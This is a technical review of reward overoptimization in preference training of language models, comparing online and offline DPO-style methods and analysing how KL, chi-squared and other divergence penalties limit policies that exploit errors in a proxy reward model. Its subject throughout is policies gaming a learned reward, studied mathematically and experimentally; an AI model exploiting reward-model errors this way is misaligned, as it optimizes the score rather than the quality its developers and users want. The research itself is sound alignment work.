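The experiment covered summarization, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. For each task, an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabeled the answer pairs in an existing dataset. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training used a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model, trained on the same pairs, to label the policy's new answers. The policies also had 770 million parameters. The gold model then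 compared their answers with those of a policy trained online against the gold model itself.

Both methods overoptimized on all four tasks, but online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL and reached a higher peak. The difference between the peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two tasks. Online training's advantage was not guaranteed in this setup, because it has no more information about the gold model's preferences than offline training does. The proxy learned from the same labels and makes mistakes that the policy can exploit.

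Unlike the change of loss, this change produced a new curve, since stretching the axis would not explain the higher peak. The offline method also had the advantage of a wider search for good settings, with runs at three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. The online method used one setting, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task. Online training needed more computing power, though, and the comparison did not try to equalize this. The prompts came from the training data, so the results do not show how either method handles new prompts.

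### What did not explain the gap

Online training may do better because it covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the policy starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. Shuffling the same pairs removed most of the online advantage, except on Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data came close to online performance.

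Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which fell only when the order was heavily mixed. The answers therefore need to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily from the current one itself. A developer might get much of the benefit by generating new pairs periodically instead of at every step.

Another possible explanation is that the original dataset contained poor answers. To test this, the researchers used the final online policy, which was very good, to write both answers in each pair, and the gold model to label them. An offline policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model. According to the usual theory, it should have improved on the policy that wrote the data. The researchers suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes the data could contain any answer.

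They also trained on pairs from different stages of the online run. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later stages. A greater contrast between the two answers did not help by itself. The original dataset was hard to beat, probably because the team had fine-tuned the starting model on its answers, which therefore resembled the model's own. Developers who train offline may therefore do better sampling pairs from their own starting model than collecting answers from a much stronger one.

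The other three explanations did not account for the gap either:

- **Accuracy.** The proxy preference model ranked 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. But more accurate offline policies did not write better answers. The online policies wrote better answers than the offline ones, although they ranked slightly fewer than half of the dataset's pairs correctly.
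- **The loss.** The researchers replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the better answer in each pair. Online training kept its advantage except on Chatbot Arena. With this simpler loss, however, training on the shuffled online data matched online training at the KLs it reached, so the range of answers may matter more here.
- **Model size.** Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. The 3-billion-parameter policies had higher peaks than the smaller ones, at about the same KL.

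Recent samples probably help because the penalty in these losses acts only on answers in the training pairs, and recent pairs contain the answers the policy actually gives.

The models in this comparison are very small by current standards, but later work suggests the same conclusion. In the 2026 experiment by Choi and colleagues, DPO on fixed pairs achieved only about half the ideal gain for its KL. Other 2026 experiments used GRPO and online DPO, which avoid this weakness by sampling from the current policy.

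### Later attempts to improve the offline curve

Sampling from the policy during training is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get more quality out of the same KL with a fixed dataset. Three methods have been tested by plotting quality against KL:

| Method | What changes during training | Model and task | Judge of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DPO | The weight of each preference pair | Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Gold reward model |
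| ε-DPO | The value of β for each pair | Gemma-2-2B, dialogue | PairRM, a model that compares two answers |
| TR-DPO | The reference policy | Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | GPT-4 |

#### Importance-sampled DPO

IS-DPO, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, makes old pairs count as if they came from the current policy. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

w = [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] × [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

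If the policy has become half as likely to generate each answer, w is ¼ and the pair has a quarter of its usual influence. If the reference model generated the pairs and could have generated any answer the policy gives, the weighted loss equals the online loss on average. In practice, a few pairs can have very large weights because the ratios are products over all the tokens in an answer, so w is capped. A cap of about 2.7 worked best in the paper's tests, with a win rate of about 92%.

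At β = 0.01, IS-DPO ended at a much lower KL than DPO and did not show DPO's decline. At β = 0.1, it reached a higher KL and a higher win rate than DPO. Its d stayed at about 5.5, or a KL of roughly 30 nats. The probabilities of the dataset's answers fall during training, so the importance weights shrink and the updates get smaller. The paper compares this to early stopping.

Both results could lie on a single curve. At β = 0.01, the method may have kept DPO from going past the peak, and at β = 0.1 it may have moved the policy closer to the peak. This would change only the policy's position on the curve, but it would still be useful because the developer would not need a judge to decide when to stop. IS-DPO also had the highest average win rates in the experiment, which suggests a better curve. Confirming this would require showing that IS-DPO beats DPO's best early checkpoint over a full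 range of β, not just DPO at the same β or at the end of training.

Results on Anthropic's dialogue data depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers in 74.0% of comparisons, against 71.1% for DPO. With a reward model as the judge, the win rates were 84.6% and 81.8%. Adding a length correction to DPO raised its win rate to 83.9% with the reward model but lowered it to 58.0% with GPT-4. The same paper also tested chi-squared preference optimization, which changes the divergence.

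#### A separate β for each pair

Lee and colleagues developed ε-DPO, which raises or lowers β for individual pairs. It estimates how strongly the policy would favor the chosen answer if training had used a slightly different β. The estimate combines the next-token scores of the policy and the reference, which DPO computes anyway. The method uses β/(1 + ε) for a pair if a smaller β would separate the two answers more clearly, and β/(1 − ε) if a larger β would, where ε is a small constant. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

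Changing the average β would only move the policy along the curve of win rate against KL, but varying β between preference pairs could change which answers the policy learns to prefer. The researchers trained DPO and ε-DPO with starting β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and plotted win rate against KL. The best ε-DPO policy had a higher win rate than the best DPO policy.

This could be a new curve, but four values of β are too few to locate DPO's peak precisely. ε-DPO changes β during training, so it can reach values between those four. Some of its advantage may come from this finer search. Running DPO at more values of β and evaluating its intermediate checkpoints would test this.

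#### Updating the reference

Gorbatovski and colleagues applied their gradual and complete updates of the reference model to DPO, IPO and KTO, a related method that has separate loss terms for good and bad answers. They varied β for each method and plotted GPT-4's ratings of the answers against KL from the original model. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

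At low KL, the methods had similar ratings with and without reference updates. At higher KL, ratings began to decline without updates but kept improving with them and reached a higher peak. This pattern fits a new curve of ratings against KL. As with the resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested, the improvement must come from the path that training takes. The researchers suggest that DPO's loss surface flattens as the margin grows, which makes it hard to reverse an early drop in the probability of good answers. Replacing the reference returns the margin to zero and restores the curvature.

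They also tested this on a toy problem from Rafailov and colleagues' paper, in which a small network makes a series of three-way choices and learns from one preference pair. Ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training data. With reference updates, the probability of those sequences fell on average over 100 runs.

Larger models gave mixed results. In summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, judged by GPT-4, TR-DPO with complete updates beat ordinary DPO by 49% to 41%, and the rest were ties. With gradual updates, TR-DPO lost by 40% to 48%. These comparisons do not control for KL.

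Lee and colleagues also plotted TR-DPO against KL, with less favorable results. It ended farther from the original model than either DPO or ε-DPO, and its quality was lower than ε-DPO's at the same KL. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because TR-DPO's curve could lie above DPO's and below ε-DPO's. The two teams also used different models and judges. The evidence of a new curve is better for TR-DPO than for the other two methods, but it comes from only 150 prompts and an automated judge.

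#### Benchmark gains without a KL axis

Benchmark scores are less informative about the curve, and the gains they show depend heavily on the baseline. Gorbatovski and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 43.5% on AlpacaEval 2 for TR-DPO with gradual updates, compared with 33.9% for their own DPO model. That gain of almost 10 points falls to about 3 if the baseline is the 40.3% that Lee and colleagues list for DPO in a similar Llama-3 setting. ε-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than TR-DPO, at 46.4%, but a lower raw win rate, at 44.9% to 46.8%. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether to correct for length.

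*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the target margin for each pair according to how far the policy has already moved on that pair. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that this controls KL implicitly, and they report a length-controlled win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2. But their argument approximates the forward KL with log-ratios on the dataset's answers, so it does not guarantee a limit on the KL of the answers that the policy writes. Without a KL measurement, the win rate also cannot show whether the method improves on DPO's curve of quality against KL or reaches a better point on the same curve.

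## What theory says about replacing KL with another divergence

DPO, IPO and SLiC all aim for a policy regularized by KL, and updating the reference during training also keeps KL in the objective. A developer can instead replace KL with another f-divergence, such as chi-squared. This changes the ideal policy, which is the one a perfect optimizer would find for a given proxy score. Ideal policies have exact formulas, so we can calculate how their curves of true quality against KL differ. For policies learned from limited data, there are theoretical guarantees under stronger assumptions.

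### The ideal policy for any f-divergence

The objective is the expected proxy score minus β × D_f(policy ‖ reference). Let u be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for one answer, r its proxy score, and f′ the slope of f. Moving a little probability to this answer adds r to the expected score and βf′(u) to the penalty, per unit of probability. At the optimum, r − βf′(u) has the same value τ for every answer that keeps some probability, because otherwise moving probability between two answers would raise the objective. Solving for u gives

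u = (f′)⁻¹((r − τ)/β)

where τ takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. The slope of a convex function increases with u, so its inverse is also increasing. Every f-divergence therefore leads to a policy that multiplies the reference probabilities by an increasing function of the proxy score.

Wu and colleagues give this formula for divergences that never let an answer's probability reach zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) extends it to divergences that allow zero probabilities, such as chi-squared, by setting u to zero for answers with low enough scores.

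| Divergence | Multiplier u for an answer with score r | Growth at high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp((r − τ)/β) | Exponential |
| Chi-squared | 1 + (r − τ)/(2β), or 0 if that is negative | Linear |
| Forward KL | β/(τ − r) | Without limit as r approaches τ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2 exp((τ − r)/β) − 1) | Without limit as r approaches τ + 0.69β |

Two answers with the same score always get the same multiplier, so if a padded answer and a complete one both score 3, no choice of f can favor the complete one. If the padded answer scores higher, its multiplier is at least as large as the complete one's under every f-divergence. As β approaches zero, all these policies converge to giving only the top-scoring answer, so their curves start and end at the same points and can differ only in between.

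Changing the divergence is also equivalent to keeping KL and reshaping the proxy score. A KL-penalized policy trained on the score β log u(r), instead of r, has exactly the multipliers u(r). Under chi-squared, the reshaped score is the logarithm of a linear function of r, which compresses high scores. This works similarly to capping every reward at one fixed value, except that the reshaping depends on β and, through τ, on the prompt.

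### When no divergence beats KL

The ideal KL-penalized policy has the highest expected proxy score of any policy with the same KL from the reference policy. Any other policy's expected proxy score at that KL is lower by β × KL(other policy ‖ KL-penalized policy), where β is the penalty strength that gives the KL-penalized policy that KL.

Whether the extra proxy score improves true quality depends on h(r), the average true quality of answers with proxy score r. Because ideal policies treat equally scored answers alike, their expected true quality is the average of h(r) over the scores they produce. If h is a rising straight line, the policy with the highest proxy score also has the highest true quality, so replacing KL with another f-divergence cannot improve true quality at the same KL. With many prompts, the line must have the same slope for each prompt. This result covers the case Gao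 and colleagues worked through, where the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise.

If h flattens or falls at high scores, a penalty that promotes the top answers less can do better. The earlier length example has this shape, since answers that score 0, 2 and 3 have true quality 0, 2 and 0. At a KL of 1.21 nats, the ideal policies are:

| Penalty | Terse | Complete | Padded | Proxy score | True quality |
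|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 4% | 77% | 19% | 2.12 | 1.55 |
| Chi-squared | 0% | 95% | 5% | 2.05 | 1.90 |

The KL penalty makes padded answers 19 times as common as in the reference. Chi-squared makes them 5 times as common, and the rest of its budget goes to eliminating terse answers. With KL, true quality does not exceed 1.58 at any β. In this example, chi-squared therefore produces a different curve rather than just moving along the KL curve.

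Choi and colleagues derive a formula for the slope of the KL-penalized curve that shows where it peaks:

change in true quality per nat = β × Cov(true quality, proxy score) / Var(proxy score)

The covariance and variance are computed over the current policy's own answers. The curve peaks when the covariance reaches zero, so true quality can decline only if h falls somewhere in the range of scores that the policy produces. Best-of-n also selects only by score, so it can't lower true quality if h always rises. True quality did decline in the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues, so h must have fallen at high scores there, and another divergence could therefore beat KL.

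### Small KL budgets

Near the reference policy, we can calculate how much the choice of divergence matters. Choi and colleagues derive the coefficients of their PACE formula, gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL, from the ideal KL-penalized policy. Let E[…] be an average over the reference policy's answers. Let J be an answer's true quality minus the reference average, and let Z be its proxy score in standard deviations from the reference average. Let κ = E[Z³], which is positive when a few scores lie far above the rest.

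The multiplier is proportional to exp(sZ), where s is the standard deviation of the proxy score divided by β. For small s, expanding the exponential gives

gain ≈ s·E[JZ] + ½s²·E[JZ²]

KL ≈ ½s² + ⅓κs³

Solving the second line for s gives s ≈ √(2·KL) − ⅔κ·KL. Putting this into the first line gives

A = √2·E[JZ]

B = E[JZ²] − ⅔κ·E[JZ]

When the proxy correlates positively with true quality, skew in the proxy lowers B because a few extreme answers account for more of the KL. The 2022 best-of-n formula, d(a − b·d), has the same form. Since d is the square root of the KL, it expands to a√KL − b·KL, so a corresponds to A and −b to B. However, its constants came from fits over much larger KL budgets.

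The published result covers only the KL penalty. What follows is a new derivation that extends it to other f-divergences. First, rescale f so that its second derivative at u = 1 is 1, which only changes what a given β means. Then define c as −½ times the third derivative of f at u = 1. Near the reference, the multiplier is

u ≈ 1 + sZ + cs²(Z² − 1)

The −1 keeps the average multiplier at 1. The gain and the KL become

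gain ≈ s·E[JZ] + cs²·E[JZ²]

KL ≈ ½s² + (c − ⅙)κs³

Eliminating s as before leaves A unchanged and gives

B = 2c(E[JZ²] − κ·E[JZ]) + ⅓κ·E[JZ]

For reverse KL, c is ½, and the formula reduces to the published B.

| Divergence | c |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0 |
| Chi-squared plus KL, as ½(u − 1)² + u log u | ¼ |
| Reverse KL | ½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ¾ |
| Forward KL | 1 |

Because A is the same for every divergence, all the curves coincide at very small budgets, where switching divergences only moves the policy along the shared curve. The curves separate as the B term grows. The quantity E[JZ²] − κ·E[JZ] measures the bend in h. It is zero when h is a straight line, negative when h bends down and positive when h bends up. With a downward bend, a smaller c gives higher true quality at the same KL, and the advantage of chi-squared over KL is about the size of the bend times the KL value. With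 an upward bend, where the highest-scoring answers are even better than a straight line would predict, the order reverses.

Replacing KL with another divergence lowers the proxy score at a given KL by an amount proportional to KL^1.5. At small KL budgets, this loss is much smaller than the effect of a bend, which is proportional to KL.

### Four answers and a wrong reward model

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization when preference data are scarce. They illustrate this with one prompt, four possible answers and n preference pairs. With n = 10, the setup is:

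| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Weak | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Both answers in each pair come from the reference, so there is a 12% chance that ten pairs include neither rare answer. In that case, the data don't show which rare answer is good. In the example, the learner is given that one of the two is worth 1 and the other 0, and it picks the wrong one as the good answer.

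Huang and colleagues compare penalties at equal β, where chi-squared is the stronger restraint. Comparing the ideal policies at equal KL removes that difference:

| KL (nats) | True reward, KL penalty | True reward, chi-squared | Proxy score, KL penalty | Proxy score, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.394 | 0.392 |
| 0.18 | 0.335 | 0.371 | 0.479 | 0.472 |
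| 0.626 | 0.291 | 0.417 | 0.637 | 0.583 |
| 1.00 | 0.238 | 0.285 | 0.727 | 0.715 |

With the KL penalty, true reward peaks at 0.335 when the KL is about 0.15 nats and falls back to its starting level by 0.56 nats. With the chi-squared penalty, true reward rises to a peak of 0.417 at 0.626 nats, the point where the policy no longer gives the weak answer or the rare good one. Because the peaks differ in height, stretching the first curve along the KL axis would not produce the second. The chi-squared penalty also eventually allows overoptimization, since a small enough β leaves only the rare bad answer.

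The small-budget formula predicts true rewards of 0.330 for KL and 0.339 for chi-squared at 0.05 nats, within 0.002 of the exact values. At 0.18 nats, it predicts 0.344 for KL and 0.375 for chi-squared, and the KL prediction is already 0.009 too high. The formula explains why the curves separate, but budgets of several nats still require measurements.

If the learner had guessed right, the proxy score would be the true reward, and the KL penalty would do better at every budget. But the data fit both guesses equally well, so it makes sense to average over them. The average true reward at 0.18 nats is then 0.407 with KL and 0.421 with chi-squared. At 0.626 nats, it is 0.464 with KL and 0.500 with chi-squared. Chi-squared does better because an answer with a proxy score of 1 is equally likely to have a true reward of 1 or 0, and the average of 0.5 is no better than the standard answer. Uncertainty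 about the top scores is therefore enough to flatten h, even if the reward model has no bias toward bad answers.

Even so, no f-divergence solves the problem completely. The rare bad answer has the highest score, so its multiplier is always at least as large as the standard answer's. This limits the true reward to 0.455 under any f-divergence, while a policy that always gave the standard answer would get 0.5.

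The example also suggests why the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers usually both fall in DPO training. Once β is below about 0.23, the KL-penalized policy gives the standard answer less than its original 50% probability, even though raters usually prefer that answer to the weak one. The lost probability goes to the rare bad answer, which never appears in the data.

### A guarantee based on coverage

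Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. χPO calculates the margin between two answers from u + log u instead of log u, and limits the margin's size. The new expression is the slope of ½(u − 1)² + u log u, so χPO in effect combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. Chi-squared alone would not work because it can reduce an answer's probability to zero, and the answer's score then can't be calculated from u. In the four-answer example, the true reward under the combined penalty peaks at about 0.373 at 0.46 nats, between the peaks of the two separate penalties.

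If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL-penalized policy can make an answer up to exp(R/β) times as common as it is in the reference policy, but the combined penalty limits this ratio to 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Chi-squared also has a direct connection to reward model error. Define a policy's coverage coefficient C as the average of u over the policy's own answers, which equals 1 + χ². A high C means that the policy often gives answers that are rare in the reference, and therefore rare in the data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

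average error on the policy's answers ≤ √(C × mean squared error on the reference's answers)

Limiting chi-squared therefore limits how much worse the reward model can become as the policy moves. Limiting KL does not guarantee this in general, because a policy can have a small KL and a very large C.

The main theorem compares χPO with any other policy, whose coverage coefficient we can call C*. With high probability, the true reward of χPO falls short of the other policy's by at most a constant times

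M√(C*/n) + βC* + M²/(βn)

n is the number of preference pairs, and M grows with the range of rewards and the number of policies the model could represent. The middle term reflects the harm from too much restraint, and the last term reflects the harm from too little. With the best β, the total is proportional to M√(C*/n). χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the coverage of the worst-covered policy it might learn. In a more elaborate version of the four-answer example, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO does badly at every β, so tuning alone does not explain χPO's advantage there.

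The theorem assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference policy, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that training finds the exact optimum among policies that include the ideal one. The Bradley–Terry assumption is important because, as the researchers prove, a guarantee of this kind is impossible for preferences that no single score can represent, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

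The numbers in the bound are also large. M contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 400 for rewards between 0 and 3, and the number of pairs needed grows with its square. C* is at least e^KL, so it is at least 22,000 for a comparison policy 10 nats from the reference. The theorem is therefore informative mainly about policies close to the reference. Choosing the best β also requires knowing the coverage and true reward of policies that nobody has evaluated, and the researchers say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

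### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make no assumption about where the proxy came from. They require only that it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the reference policy's behavior. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference, their theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

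for any policy that gives only answers the reference could give. The proof splits the standardized proxy score into ρ times the standardized true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy with a given χ² can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

In the four-answer example, ρ is 0.41. At 0.18 nats, the theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.337 for the chi-squared policy, which gets 0.371. For the KL-penalized policy, it guarantees at least 0.309, and the policy gets 0.335. The guarantee is weaker for the KL-penalized policy because KL-penalized training does not maximize the bound.

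A higher correlation gives a stronger guarantee, despite the factor of 1/ρ. The bound is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, which rises with ρ. This maximum is 0.22 standard deviations per unit of √χ² for ρ = 0.41 and 0.63 for ρ = 0.9.

A positive guarantee is also not always possible. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never above zero. Something similar can happen in chat if most of the correlation comes from differences between prompts. Easy prompts may get high proxy scores and high true rewards regardless of the policy's answers, and the policy can't affect which prompts it gets. If such differences account for 90% of the variance in the proxy score, the same algebra shows that the bound can be positive only when ρ is above 0.95.

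The theorem is also of little use at the budgets common in RLHF. A policy with a KL of 10 nats has a χ² of at least 22,000, so √χ² is at least 148. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the proxy score would have to rise by 21 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. We can therefore infer very little about such a policy from correlation under the reference, though the policy may still be good.

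χ² compares the probabilities of whole answers when a chatbot gives one answer per prompt. Small changes in individual actions can add up when an agent acts over many steps, so Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy encounters each situation and takes each action. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference left patients with very different glucose levels. The researchers prove that, with almost no exceptions, penalizing only action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in such settings, so replacing KL with χ² in that penalty is not enough.

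### Errors with heavy tails

The strongest theoretical result against KL shows that it can fail to guard against rare, enormous errors in the proxy score. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy scores and KL arbitrarily close to zero.

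The new policy raises the total probability of all answers that score above some high threshold t to 1/t. These answers score at least t, so the expected proxy score rises by about 1 or more. Suppose the reference produces a score above t with probability t⁻³. The new policy then has a KL of only 0.013 nats with t = 1,000, and 0.00003 nats with t = 1,000,000. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, which is not a heavy tail, the same change would give a KL of about 1 nat at either threshold. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model and true quality has a light tail, the new policy is no better than the reference, despite its high proxy score.

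Chi-squared prevents this particular failure. The same policies have a χ² of about 1,000 at the first threshold and 1,000,000 at the second, so the penalty grows as the errors become more extreme. The expected proxy score can't rise by more than √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference. This protection requires the proxy score's variance under the reference to be finite. With a tail of t⁻¹·⁵, the variance is infinite, and χ² also approaches zero as t grows.

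More extreme errors would require a stronger penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). For a single prompt, a penalty of order 2 therefore gives policies on the same curve as chi-squared, but at different values of β. Higher orders promote top-scoring answers even less than order 2 does. At order 3, the multiplier grows with the square root of the amount by which the score exceeds a cutoff.

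Zhang and colleagues show that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting Rényi divergence keeps the expected proxy score finite, but limiting KL does not. They also bound how fast the proxy score grows under best-of-n. If the chance of a score above t falls like exp(−t^θ), the highest of n scores grows roughly as (log n)^(1/θ). Raising n from 10 to 1,000 then multiplies the highest score by about 1.7 for θ = 2 (a light tail) and by about 9 for θ = ½ (a heavy tail). These results bound the proxy score but do not show that true quality improves.

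Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem proves that bad policies with low KL exist, not that training finds them. They expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds. They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 points of proxy score. They did not search every possible sequence, so they can't rule out heavy tails, but this evidence gives no reason to attribute ordinary overoptimization to them.

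If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, another of their theorems shows that true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues suggest that real curves decline because the errors are not independent of true quality. Their counterexample shows how much this matters. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. For answers between −1 and 1, the proxy has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it has none. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. But the very highest scores come almost entirely from answers in that middle range with lucky errors, so average true quality approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, instead of growing without limit. (A footnote in the paper gives the limit as zero, but for these distributions it is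 1.)

In that example, h rises to about 0.9 at a score of 1.7, drops to about 0.3 at a score of 4, and then climbs slowly toward 1. Another divergence can weight these scores differently, but as β falls, any weighting that increases with the score eventually favors the same lucky answers.

### Learning from new labels

The guarantees above assume a reward model that is either fixed or learned from a fixed dataset. Wu and colleagues analyze online training, in which the learner chooses two answers in each round, gets a new preference label and updates its reward estimate. They propose two algorithms that work with any f-divergence whose optimal policy gives every answer nonzero probability. These divergences include reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared plus KL, but not pure chi-squared.

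The first algorithm's total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, and the shortfall of the second algorithm's final policy shrinks as 1/T. The choice of divergence affects only the constants in these bounds, which depend on how sensitive the policy is to errors in the estimated score. A small increase in an answer's score raises its multiplier u by some percentage. At the same β, that percentage is u times as large under forward KL as under KL, and 1/(1 + 2u) times as large under the paper's version of chi-squared plus KL. If an answer is ten times as common as in the reference, an error in its score therefore has ten times the effect under forward KL that it has under KL, and about a twentieth of the effect under the combined penalty.

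Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with ten possible answers and a linear reward. The combined chi-squared and KL penalty led to a smaller shortfall than KL alone, as expected from the constants. However, they measured each shortfall against the best value of that penalty's own objective, which is true reward minus the penalty. A policy very close to the optimum for the combined penalty can still have a lower true reward than a policy farther from the optimum for KL. The analysis shows that learners can approach the optimum efficiently under many divergences, but it does not compare the true reward of those optima at equal KL.

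## What experiments show when the divergence is changed

In theory, replacing KL with another divergence can give better policies at the same KL, but experiments on language models have not clearly confirmed this. With chi-squared penalties, quality has held up better when the penalty is weaker or training runs longer, but there is little evidence that they raise the best quality a developer can reach. Researchers have mostly compared divergences at equal β or by final score instead of at equal KL. Work on forward KL and Jensen–Shannon has mostly measured how varied the answers are rather than overoptimization.

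### DPO with other divergences

Wang and colleagues' f-DPO extends DPO to other divergences by replacing the implicit reward β log u with βf′(u), where u is again the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Training is otherwise the same. f-DPO works for reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences, which range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. It does not work for pure chi-squared.

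The same β leads to very different distances under these divergences. Suppose the reference gives two answers 50% each and 80% of raters prefer answer A. With β = 1 and unlimited preference data, f-DPO would produce the following policies:

| Penalty | Probability of answer A | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared plus KL | 67% | 0.06 |
| Forward KL | 76% | 0.14 |
| Reverse KL | 80% | 0.19 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 90% | 0.38 |

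With only two possible answers, all four policies lie on the same curve. Comparing them at equal β would make the penalties look different, even though the policies differ only in their position on that curve.

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They plotted reward against divergence for f-DPO at β = 0.1 and for PPO at four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.3. At the same divergence, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO. The experiment compares training methods under one divergence penalty at a time, so it does not show which penalty is best.

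Comparing penalties would require measuring KL for every policy. In the earlier length example, the policies trained with KL and chi-squared penalties both had a KL of 1.21 nats, but plotting each policy by the divergence used in its own penalty would put them at 1.21 and 2.4.

The film-review experiment also could not show overoptimization in PPO, because PPO trained directly on the classifier that measured quality, leaving no proxy error to exploit. When the proxy is exact, no other ideal policy can achieve higher quality than the ideal KL-penalized policy at equal KL.

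When the researchers subtracted a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from the reward, the penalty varied so widely that PPO could not learn an accurate value function (its estimate of expected reward). Moving the penalty into the loss worked better. The printed formula for the reward penalty may be part of the problem, because it averages f(u) over samples from the policy, while an f-divergence averages it over samples from the reference model. A bad PPO result with an unusual divergence may therefore reflect the implementation more than the divergence.

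The second experiment used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's dialogue data. To measure variety, the team sampled 25 answers per prompt.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
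| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence involves a tradeoff between accuracy and variety. But a policy that has barely moved from its reference would also have low accuracy and high variety, and a developer could probably get a similar result by keeping reverse KL and raising β. Because the table does not include KL, readers cannot tell whether changing the divergence produces a different tradeoff curve or only moves the policy to another point on the same curve.

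The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of quality. They are probably the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that this share has little or no correlation with win rates under DPO. All six figures are exact multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by a single pair, and forward KL is not clearly better than guessing. The table does not show how much the figures vary across random seeds.

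GPT-4 judged some answers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and rated f-DPO as comparable to or better than PPO. The main comparison again held the divergence fixed.

A low divergence may also help keep a model calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Wang and colleagues prove that two policies' calibration errors can differ by at most 2√(2·KL), averaged over prompts. Calibration error cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.125 nats. In their experiments, a larger β limited the growth in calibration error during training.

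### Fitting one target in several ways

In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) instead varied the divergence used to train the policy to match a target distribution. They compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). For preferences with a numerical score, the target was the usual solution to the RLHF objective, so the penalty toward the reference was still KL. A perfect optimizer would therefore reach the same policy with all four divergences.

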